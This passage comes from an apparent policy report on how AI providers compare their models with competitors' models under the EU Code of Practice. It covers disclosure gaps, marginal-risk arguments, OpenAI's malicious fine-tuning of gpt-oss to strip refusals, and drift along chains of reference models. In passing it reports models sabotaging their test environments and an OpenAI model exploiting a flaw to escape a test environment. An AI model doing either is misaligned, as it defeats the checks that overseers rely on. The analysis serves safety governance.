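Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed far more about risks and mitigations than about how they built their models. DeepSeek, whose model is open-weight, did the reverse. N's provider would therefore be missing different information about C and W. IBM's scores show that providers largely choose to keep such information secret, although IBM's Granite models don't compete at the frontier, where training details are worth more to rivals.

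A company can earn a point on the index for information that a competitor can't use. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Only IBM released them for its risk evaluations. Three companies published evidence of how well their mitigations work. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so N's provider has no published figure for correcting C's scores.

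Developers disclose almost as little about training compute. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that outside estimates suggest used the most. Those estimates could help N's provider, but the people who make them don't have the developers' records. The Commission's list of models with systemic risk is at best a sign that C passed the threshold of 10^25 operations, which a model can exceed by a little or a hundredfold.

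The index scored models from around May 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5, so it can't show what developers disclose about this year's models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its seven expert reviewers gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and the other six companies between D+ and D-. The information-sharing grade also reflects policy positions and voluntary pledges, so it measures disclosure only roughly. For risk assessment, no company did better than a C+. The reviewers criticised xAI for publishing no results on whether its models can automate AI research.

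A system card may mention a test without giving enough detail for a comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 4, whose system card mentions tests of whether the model could help malicious actors with weapons attacks but omits the tests' methods and scope. A competitor therefore cannot judge how thoroughly Meta tested for this risk.

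*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can link the safety documents of nine providers to the models customers use. Seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results, but none of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering queries is the one the document describes. One author did the scoring, but the other audited the evidence, and both searched for counterexamples before recording that no provider met a criterion.

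The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 39 such summaries and believes that another 20 models should have one. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations and found that public data on their models' impacts after release is scattered and incomplete.

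### What the AI Office can see

The AI Office has most of the information about other providers' models that N's provider lacks. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a Model Report describes the model's architecture, training method and data. It explains how the signatory elicited the model's abilities in each relevant evaluation, and it compares the risks with safeguards in place to the risks of the fully elicited model. The signatory must also keep a more detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years and hand it over on request.

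N's provider can't read any of this. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information that they receive. A signatory that has to publish a summary of its Model Report need only describe its results and safeguards at a high level, and it may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. These limits are reasonable, because a full account of C's filters would help attackers as well as competitors. But a comparison often depends on the details that a signatory may remove.

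The AI Office could still warn one provider about a risk it found at another, and the provider would have to consider the warning. But the chapter doesn't oblige the AI Office to send such warnings, and confidentiality limits what they can include. A general warning that models have begun to sabotage their own test environments would reveal little, but a warning that a particular filter design fails against a particular attack could reveal whose filter it is, especially if only a handful of companies have such models.

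The Commission may be able to get around this, because it can now evaluate models itself. If C's report describes a dangerous behaviour, the AI Office could look for the same behaviour in N and tell N's provider what it found, without mentioning C. It could also use C's report to check a claim that N is similarly safe. If N's filters were clearly weaker than C's, the AI Office could ask for better evidence without explaining why.

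Comparing the two reports would take time and expertise. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" there. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise argues that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise and investment needed to oversee AI agents. The AI Office may therefore hold both reports without anyone having compared them.

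### Sharing between developers

Developers can also exchange information directly, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. N's provider could learn of a new jailbreak or an unexpected ability this way long before it appears in a system card. But the members decide what to share, and a provider outside the forum may not receive any of it. The forum is also better suited to sharing warnings than the full records that N's provider would need to use C as a reference model.

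Members of the Frontier Model Forum have little commercial reason to disclose more. Wan and colleagues scored five of them on a transparency index, and all five landed in the middle. They suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

Competition law also limits what providers can share. EU law prohibits agreements and coordinated behaviour that restrict competition, and rivals that exchange commercially sensitive information can break this rule. Sharing a description of a jailbreak is unlikely to be a problem. Sharing release dates, prices or the expected abilities of an unreleased model is riskier, because companies could use them to coordinate. If C's maker gave N's provider its full Model Report, both would need to separate safety information from business plans, because the report also describes how the signatory intends to develop the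 model over the next six months.

The Code does allow one kind of joint estimate. Signatories must forecast when they will have a model in a higher risk category, and they may use aggregate forecasts produced with other providers. Aggregates carry less legal risk because they don't reveal any one company's plans. For the same reason, N's provider can't learn anything specific about C from them.

### Evaluators who test several developers' models

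AISI, METR and CAISI have tested models from several developers, sometimes with safeguards switched off. When they publish results for both N and C, N's provider can compare the two models under much better matched conditions than their system cards allow. But the evaluators choose which models and risks to test, and they may not publish everything they learn.

How much an evaluator learns depends on the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes levels of information that a developer could provide. At the minimal level, the evaluator learns what the developer says about its internal tests, including any conflicting results. At a higher level, the evaluator learns the thresholds at which filters act and how well they perform. The paper suggests that developers could redact sensitive details or use non-disclosure agreements.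 These agreements may persuade C's maker to reveal more to the evaluator, but they stop the evaluator from passing that information on to N's provider.

An evaluator that has tested both models on the same tasks could instead tell N's provider whether N scored below C, without revealing C's score. C's maker would have to consent, since even that answer reveals something about C. N's provider would get a sound comparison of scores but would still know little about C's architecture or safeguards, so the visibility condition would remain a problem.

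### Testing a rival's model directly

N's provider can also pay for access to C and run its own tests. This removes the doubts about the harness and the number of attempts, but C's filters stay on, and N's provider still can't be sure which model is answering.

All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer dated or otherwise versioned names for their models, but only two publish which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times. Providers can also change filters, system prompts or how they route queries between models without changing any name. N's provider should therefore use a dated version where one exists. It should also run the same prompts at the start and end of its tests, since a clear change in the answers would suggest that C had changed.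 Turning off random sampling makes the answers more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that the same version is still running.

Providers' contract terms may be a bigger obstacle. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or prohibit some competitive uses in ways that could discourage testing. These terms matter more to N's provider than to a university, because N's provider is a competitor and wants to use the results in its own business. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest, but a company that tests a rival's model to avoid external evaluation of its own might not qualify.

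The Code's protection against retaliation probably wouldn't help a rival either. It covers independent external evaluators, meaning people or organisations that don't depend on the signatory. A rival could fit that definition, but C's maker sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and is unlikely to write them to include competitors.

### Bounding C's score

C's system card might report that C solved 40 percent of 200 hacking tasks but not describe the harness or give the number of attempts. When the missing information concerns a score, as it does here, N's provider can estimate how wrong the published figure might be and account for that in its safety margin.

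The true figure could be higher if C's maker used a weak setup. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers test AI models, estimates the share of a score that remains under weaker elicitation. The share is 0.90 for reasoning, 0.69 for tools and 0.53 for the scaffold, another word for the harness. The fully elicited score is then:

elicited score = published score / share that remains

If only the scaffold was weak, C could reach 40 / 0.53, or about 75 percent. The same calculation gives 44 percent for reasoning and 58 percent for tools. Combining all three would give 121 percent, which is impossible, so the method is only a rough guide. The 75 percent is probably too high anyway, because the comparison behind the scaffold figure also switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which must account for some of the drop.

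The true figure could also be lower. C's maker may have counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. If extra attempts helped C as much as they helped Sol on OpenAI's reverse-engineering benchmark (55.9 percent with one attempt, 68.7 percent with four), C's score for a single attempt would be:

40 × 55.9 / 68.7 ≈ 32.5 percent

So C's score lies somewhere between about 32.5 and 75 percent. To claim that N is no more capable than C, the provider should use the lower end. It gives N one attempt at each task, with the best elicitation it can manage, and applies the non-inferiority test with a margin of zero. If N solves 50 of the 200 tasks, or 25 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, and the upper limit is:

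−7.5 + 1.645 × 4.5 ≈ −0.1

N just passes, and would fail if it solved 51 tasks. It must score at least 15 points below C's published result. About half of that gap allows for the unknown number of attempts C had at each task, and the other half allows for chance. If C's maker had stated in the system card that C had only one attempt at each task, N could have solved 64 tasks, 14 more than the current limit, and still passed.

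If N instead solves half of the tasks, its score falls inside the range for C, so the provider can't tell which model is more capable. It should assume that N is.

The upper end is useful when the provider treats C as a warning. If N and C both score 40 percent in a plain harness, and C might reach 75 percent in a better one, N might too, so the provider should spend more effort on eliciting N before it trusts its result. The Code requires the safety margin for N's own risks to allow for weak elicitation, and lists the accuracy of similar past assessments as another factor. The provider can measure that accuracy by comparing P's score at release with the best score anyone has since obtained from it. That ratio would be a better guide to the provider's own tests than a figure from other companies' models.

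A margin can make up for missing information only if the provider can estimate a plausible worst case. It can do this for elicitation and repeated attempts, because results from other models show how much they affect scores. Nobody publishes comparable figures for overlap between training data and tests, or for near misses that a company never reported. A provider with serious doubts about either shouldn't use C as a reference, however wide the margin.

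## Arguing that a model adds little to what is already available

Even if N's provider knows too little about C to use C as a reference model, it can make the looser argument that releasing N would change little because anyone who wants to do harm can already use C and W. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other means. This risk can be small even if the model is dangerous in itself.

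### The argument step by step

1. People who might cause a particular harm can already get help with it from other models or tools.
2. N would not give them help that is materially better, cheaper or easier to get.
3. Releasing N would therefore hardly change the probability or severity of the harm.
4. A release that hardly changes the harm is acceptable.

N's provider can test the claims about existing models and about N. The claim that N's release would change little also depends on the existing help remaining available. Whether a small change is acceptable is a value judgement and cannot be settled by benchmark scores.

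The marginal risk of a single harm is a difference between two probabilities:

marginal risk of N = P(harm if N is released) − P(harm if N is not released)

The answer depends on what else is available if N's provider holds N back. Suppose these are the yearly probabilities that criminals with little training shut down a hospital network:

| Models available | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
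| N only | 4.8% |
| W and C | 5% |
| W, C and N | 5.2% |

N adds 0.2 percentage points compared with a world that already has W and C, and 3.8 points, or 19 times as much, compared with a world without AI models. Both figures are correct, so a claim about marginal risk means little unless the provider states the baseline.

### From open-weight models to competitors' models

The idea of marginal risk comes from the dispute over whether developers should let anyone download their models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined it as how much open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. An earlier policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), recommended the same two baselines.

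Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone assessing a misuse risk should describe the threat and the likely attackers, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The assessor should then give evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily new defences could deal with it, and state the remaining uncertainties. Six of seven earlier misuse studies left out some of this. Those six could not on their own show that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make them wrong.

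Kapoor and colleagues asked the same questions about two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images. Although people had long made such images with Photoshop, open models let non-experts make them of specific people on an ordinary laptop or phone, and existing defences were weak.

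N's provider could not rely on the vulnerability finding today. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated such searches with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Since then, OpenAI's models have found a previously unknown flaw and used it to escape a test environment, and open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones on hacking tasks.

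In their original proposal, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that their framework was incomplete as a basis for release decisions because it did not weigh marginal risk against benefits and could not cover risks that nobody had thought of. Developers have since applied the idea to competitors' models and drawn conclusions about release from it.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI made a detailed version of the argument in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, tested what a capable attacker could do with the larger gpt-oss model. Users can train an open-weight model further, so its refusals are weak evidence about the worst case. The researchers therefore did the harmful training themselves, which they called malicious fine-tuning.

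They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it in two risk areas:

- For biology, they used specialist data and a web browser, and taught the model to find errors that OpenAI's o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols.
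- For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden text, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology tests also covered DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from other companies.

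| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
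| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | All models scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The hacking training hardly helped. The gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. In 74 percent of the cases where the model had a browser, it didn't try to use it. Repeated attempts helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional ones at least once. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code offline, but an attacker making so many attempts on a live system would find it hard to stay hidden.

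According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group found that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, but did not think it substantially advanced the frontier.

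### How far the results support the release

OpenAI used the comparison with o3 to show that gpt-oss is below a fixed danger level, which is a claim about absolute risk. The comparison with open-weight models is about marginal risk. OpenAI made that comparison only for biology, so its case on hacking depends on absolute risk alone.

The most obvious weakness is that OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the others. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the other models' worst case. Fine-tuning the others would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead, so the omission doesn't weaken the claim that gpt-oss adds little. But the study didn't measure how dangerous the existing open-weight models could become, so it can't show that the existing level of risk was acceptable.

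The marginal claim also has an exception on the unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open-weight models even before the harmful training. OpenAI's doctoral-level experts wrote that test from their own laboratory work, so developers were unlikely to have trained on it. N's provider should take such a result more seriously than several ties on public questions. The study's ties are also weak evidence that the models were equal, because some of its margins of error were several points wide.

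Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the external tests of gpt-oss left both out. If either was better than DeepSeek R1 at biology, gpt-oss added less than those tests suggest. Open-weight models have become much better at hacking since then. Kimi K3 set a new high for them on ExploitBench, so its maker would have struggled to argue that it added nothing to what people could already download.

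The study is strong on threats, existing models and uncertainty when judged by the six questions that Kapoor and colleagues proposed, but it is weak on defences. It concentrates on what the model can do and hardly examines how laboratories, DNA suppliers or network operators would stop an attacker. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, which SecureBio's tests only partly offset because OpenAI did the fine-tuning and decided what counted as High.

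The study would probably not have earned gpt-oss an exemption under Appendix 2 of the Code. OpenAI could try to use o3 as the reference model, but people use o3 through OpenAI's servers, where the company can monitor and block them. No one can do that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss, and this difference in safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk regardless of how the models scored. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 with its refusals removed, which ordinary customers could not buy.

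### Clauses about competitors in company frameworks

Some developers' safety rules take competitors into account. In the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before lowering its standards, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

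OpenAI's framework has a section called "Marginal risk" in its chapter on safeguards, so a competitor's release can change how well OpenAI must protect a dangerous model, but it doesn't make that model less dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the points critics of the update raised.

The conditions are strict, and OpenAI must announce any change, so outsiders would know about it. But the condition on overall risk is itself a test of marginal risk. Once a competitor has released an unprotected model, overall risk is already higher, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI add less to it. The condition therefore becomes easier to meet as the competitor behaves worse. Staying more protective than the competitor may also require very little if the competitor has almost no safeguards.

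OpenAI may not keep the clause. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when it placed Astra at the Critical level for hacking. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. In that case, at least, OpenAI accepted a delay regardless of what its competitors were releasing.

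Anthropic's rules have moved from absolute towards comparative risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The February 2026 version replaced this commitment, mainly because the total risk depends on all developers. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

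The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic can use a marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead, but if the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the policy, must both approve the report.

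Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what other companies' models already do. Otherwise, readers who see only a small marginal risk could miss a large total risk. The acknowledgement also gives readers the information they need to reject the company's conclusion.

Competitors can raise Anthropic's standards too. If a competitor develops a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release. Two stronger promises apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

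- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their protection before going ahead.

Neither promise covers the case where Anthropic has no lead and some competitors are careless, which is when a marginal-risk argument is most tempting. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in that case. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, just as N's provider lacks information about C.

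### California's law and the Code

A company's own framework does not determine its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. According to that document, the company's own rules may define catastrophic risk differently. A signatory to the Code that lowered its safeguards because of a competitor would still have to justify N's risk to the AI Office.

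California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will help to make a weapon of mass destruction, commit serious crimes without supervision, or evade control, in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the public can already get substantially similar information "from a source other than a foundation model" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws).

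Textbooks, websites and search engines can therefore reduce the risk that a developer has to count, but other general-purpose models cannot. If N explains a dangerous procedure that is in no public source, its provider couldn't exclude the risk by showing that W explains it too. The law might not cover N's provider, though, because it applies only above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

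The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not apply to a model's ability to carry out an attack without supervision, even if hacking tools are free online. The wording is less clear about websites that publish answers from other models. A provider could argue that such a website is a source other than a model, though this reading would largely defeat the purpose of the exclusion.

Appendix 2 of the Code counts other general-purpose models only if they qualify as safe reference models. The competitor's system in OpenAI's clause could not qualify because it is high-risk and poorly protected.

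| Rule | Effect of other models | Must the other model be safe? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None, since only other kinds of source count | Does not arise |
| Appendix 2 of the Code | Can excuse a provider from some duties | Yes |
| OpenAI's clause | Can lower the safeguards OpenAI requires | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Can help to justify going ahead, with extra disclosure | No |

The Code accepts a pure marginal-risk argument in one place, where it exempts models from the security commitment if they are inferior to one that anyone can download.

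### Objections and replies

The existing risk may be too high. Suppose people would accept a 2 percent yearly probability of the hospital attack, but W and C have already raised it to 5 percent. The provider can argue that holding N back would leave the probability at 5 percent. This argument is fair if the risk comes from W, because nobody can recall the copies. It is weaker if much of the risk comes from gaps in C's filters, because C's maker could close them next month, and attackers could then use N instead if it had been released.

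Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels without any single release making a clear difference. A provider can guard against this by measuring what a model adds from a fixed date instead of from the latest release. Anthropic does something similar in a note to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under that baseline, an assessment of a model released in 2027 would not count competitors' models from the years in between as already available.

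The argument becomes circular when every developer can cite the others. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, each model's safeguards block a given attacker with probability b, and the attacker tries all ten. If the safeguards fail independently, then:

chance that the attacker succeeds = 1 − b^10

If ten companies' safeguards each hold with probability 0.9 and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 65 percent. If one company raises its own probability to 0.99, the chance falls only to about 62 percent, so that company can truthfully say its effort makes little difference. If all ten do the same, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Real failures are not independent, since jailbreaks often work on several models. But each company's marginal contribution is still small because the other companies' models are available, even though together the companies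 account for the whole risk.

Anthropic uses this problem as a reason not to bind itself alone. The same figures better support a rule that binds all ten, and Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems. The policy defines marginal-risk analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A single company cannot avoid those risks, but a regulator with authority over several companies could reduce them.

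A competitor's safeguards may also be stronger. Suppose N and C are equally capable, C's safeguards stop an attacker 99 percent of the time, and N's stop one 90 percent of the time. With C alone, the attacker succeeds 1 percent of the time. With both on the market, the chance of success is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or about 11 percent. Someone who compared only the models' test scores would conclude that N adds nothing, although it makes the attacker about 11 times as likely to succeed.

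The provider can answer this only with evidence that C's safeguards are no better than its own. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warned against assuming that a closed model is safe, since people also find ways around filters on company servers. This is a reason to test the filters. A provider that hasn't tested C's filters can't assume that attackers already have access to everything C could do without them.

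### When the argument holds

The argument is strongest against W, because W's maker cannot withdraw it or restore its refusals. Even then, N's provider would have to show several things for each harm:

- W is at least as good as N at the harmful task itself, under matched conditions and with comparable effort to bring out both models' abilities.
- The attackers in the scenario can really run W, including its cost, the hardware it needs and the skill to set it up.
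- N would not allow many more attempts, for example through a lower price or greater speed.
- N's tools and the software around it give attackers nothing that they couldn't easily add to W.

If W meets these conditions for hacking, the provider can reasonably conclude that N adds little risk of misuse there. It can't base this conclusion on open-weight models that it expects to catch up in a few months, because N would offer something new until they do.

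The argument works poorly for harm that nobody intends. Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, where an attacker who can't use one model will turn to another. Accidents don't follow this pattern. If a customer connects N to a production server and N deletes the company's records, the damage is the same whether or not W is free to download. N's provider could claim that the marginal risk is small here only if the same customers would otherwise have given W the same access and W would have made mistakes at least as serious.

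## Chains of comparison and how they drift

Each new model becomes part of what is already available, so the baseline for the next comparison moves. The same can happen with safe reference models. If a new model N passes the test against a reference model P, N's successor may pass against N, and so on. The latest model can then be far more capable than P even if every comparison in the chain was correct.

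### Ten small steps

Suppose P solves 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and each new model solves 2 percentage points more than the one before. The provider treats each gain as minor and uses each new model as the reference for the next one. The tenth successor solves 60 percent, 20 points more than P, although no model was more than 2 points above its own reference.

Better statistics do not prevent this. The table shows results from the non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin and 3,000 shared tasks, assuming the two models in each comparison disagree on 20 percent of tasks.

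| Successor | True lead over P | Chance of passing against its predecessor | Chance of passing against P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 points | 98% | 98% |
| 2nd | 4 points | 98% | 34% |
| 3rd | 6 points | 98% | under 1% |
| 10th | 20 points | 98% | practically none |

If the results are independent, the chance that all ten models pass against their predecessors is about 81 percent. A larger test would raise that chance, because the true gain of 2 points is within the margin. A provider that allowed gains of only 1 point would reach the same 20-point total after twenty models.

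Small increases in risk can compound in the same way. Suppose the provider treats as immaterial any increase of less than 10 percent in the yearly probability of a serious attack. Ten successive increases of 9 percent would multiply that probability by 1.09^10, or about 2.4.

### Whether Appendix 2 allows the chain

Under Appendix 2, a provider may disregard minor gains over "the safe reference model", which means its current reference model, not the first one in the chain. N came out too late to qualify as a reference by date, so it can qualify only if it completed the full risk process. But N used the exemption to skip external evaluation, and the Code's text can be read either way on whether it still qualifies.

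On the permissive reading, the process is complete for N once its provider has done everything the process requires for N. Signatories must complete the full process before they put any model on the market, so if N's shortened version did not count as complete, putting N on the market would break this rule.

On the strict reading, N cannot become a reference until external evaluators have tested it. When a reference is lost, the provider must complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, which implies that N's process still has parts missing. Later models could use P as their reference, but not N, so no chain would form.

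The permissive reading fits the release rule better, while the strict one fits the chapter's aim of mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could settle the question in guidance.

Even on the permissive reading, other parts of the Code limit drift:

- **Risk tiers.** Signatories must define measurable tiers of capability for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. These tiers do not move when the reference changes. If the next hacking tier starts at 55 percent, the eighth successor, at 56 percent, crosses it and needs the safeguards planned for that tier. But the seventh, at 54 percent, could go on sale without any external test, and the provider sets the boundaries itself.
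- **Reasonable grounds for concern.** These rule a model out as a reference, however it compares with its predecessor. A provider with a record of ten rising scores would find it hard to argue that it had no such grounds. This is an interpretation, since Appendix 2 does not mention accumulated gains.
- **Loss of reference status.** N's provider has six months to react if P fails, but the Code doesn't spell out what happens to models that relied on N. If each model loses its status only after its predecessor does, the tenth successor could keep its exemptions for up to five years. A more sensible reading is that a serious fault in P is a reason to doubt every later model that may share it, from the day the provider learns of it.

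### Reference systems on the railways

EU railway law has a longer history of accepting risks by comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers significant changes to the railway, such as new signalling. The company making the change can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the new system with a similar one, or by estimating the risk directly. The version of August 2015 sets these conditions for a reference system:

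- its safety level has proved acceptable in use, so it would still qualify for approval in the country concerned;
- it has similar functions and interfaces to the new system;
- it operates under similar operational conditions;
- it operates under similar environmental conditions.

If a reference system meets these conditions, the risks it covers count as acceptable for the new system too. If the new system differs from the reference, the company must show that it is at least as safe or add safety measures.

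| | Regulation 402/2013 | Appendix 2 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the reference is safe | Acceptable safety in use, and it would still qualify for approval | On the market before 10 July 2025, or assessed as acceptable and reported |
| Conditions of use | Must be similar | No separate condition; differences may show up in the risk scenarios |
| Small differences | At least the same level of safety | Minor capability gains allowed if they do not materially increase the risk |
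| Independent check | Always | Not before release, if the model passes |
| Effect of passing | The risk counts as acceptable | The provider is excused from some duties but must still judge the risk |

Passing has a bigger effect under the railway rules, which partly justifies their stricter conditions. But those rules keep the independent check in the case where the Code drops it. The assessor can work for the same company if they are independent of the project, and the company may reject their conclusions if it documents why. A similar arrangement would cost N's provider much less than a full external evaluation.

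P would probably fail the railway conditions as a reference for N. It has been in use for more than a year, but its provider may never have established that its safety was acceptable, and its customers use it without N's tools. The requirement that a reference "still qualify for approval" would also exclude an old model that could not pass today's tests, even if it was on sale before July 2025.

The regulation also has rules for adding up small changes and small risks. When a company decides whether a change is significant enough for the full process, it must also count recent safety-related changes that it had judged insignificant. Experts may leave very small risks unanalysed, but must consider whether these risks together stay below a set share of the total. Applied to AI models, the first rule would make a provider treat three gains of 2 points as one gain of 6. The regulation does not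 define "recent", so the rule might still miss very slow drift.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

In the United States, nearly all medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) process of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The chain of predicates can go back to devices already on sale when Congress passed the governing law in 1976, much as Appendix 2 accepts models that were on the market before July 2025.

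In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the ancestry of the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip joint in which metal moves against metal. The FDA had cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018), a blog post that reproduces much of their article, reports that they followed the chain of comparisons back more than five decades, through 95 devices.

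The chain behind the equivalence claim ended with three hip implants from before 1976, which RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) names as the McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips.

The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and larger head each resembled something in an earlier implant, but no earlier device had combined all three. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of patients needed a repeat operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. Ardaugh and colleagues thought a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, which became evident in Australian registry data after nine months.

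Appendix 2 partly allows similar combinations because a provider can choose a different reference for each risk. For biological risk, it could compare N with a model that knows biology but has no tools, and for loss of control, with a model that has tools but knows little biology. Nobody would have tested biological knowledge and tools together. The Code limits this by also requiring N to score no higher than each reference on general capabilities, but those scores may not show what N can do by combining its tools with its knowledge.

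Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, use "predicate creep" to describe how repeated small changes can produce a device that no longer resembles the original. They examined the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot whose ancestry contained 50 devices in 15 product categories, going back to a 1981 instrument for freezing tissue. Comparing the technical details of every device is slow, and the FDA often publishes too little data for it, so they suggest looking for points in the chain where the product category changes, since these may mark a new function.

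N's provider could use a similar shortcut by recording when a model in the chain first gained web access, code execution, long-term memory or the ability to hold a spoken conversation. Any of these would be a reason to compare the model with the original again, even if the scores had hardly changed.

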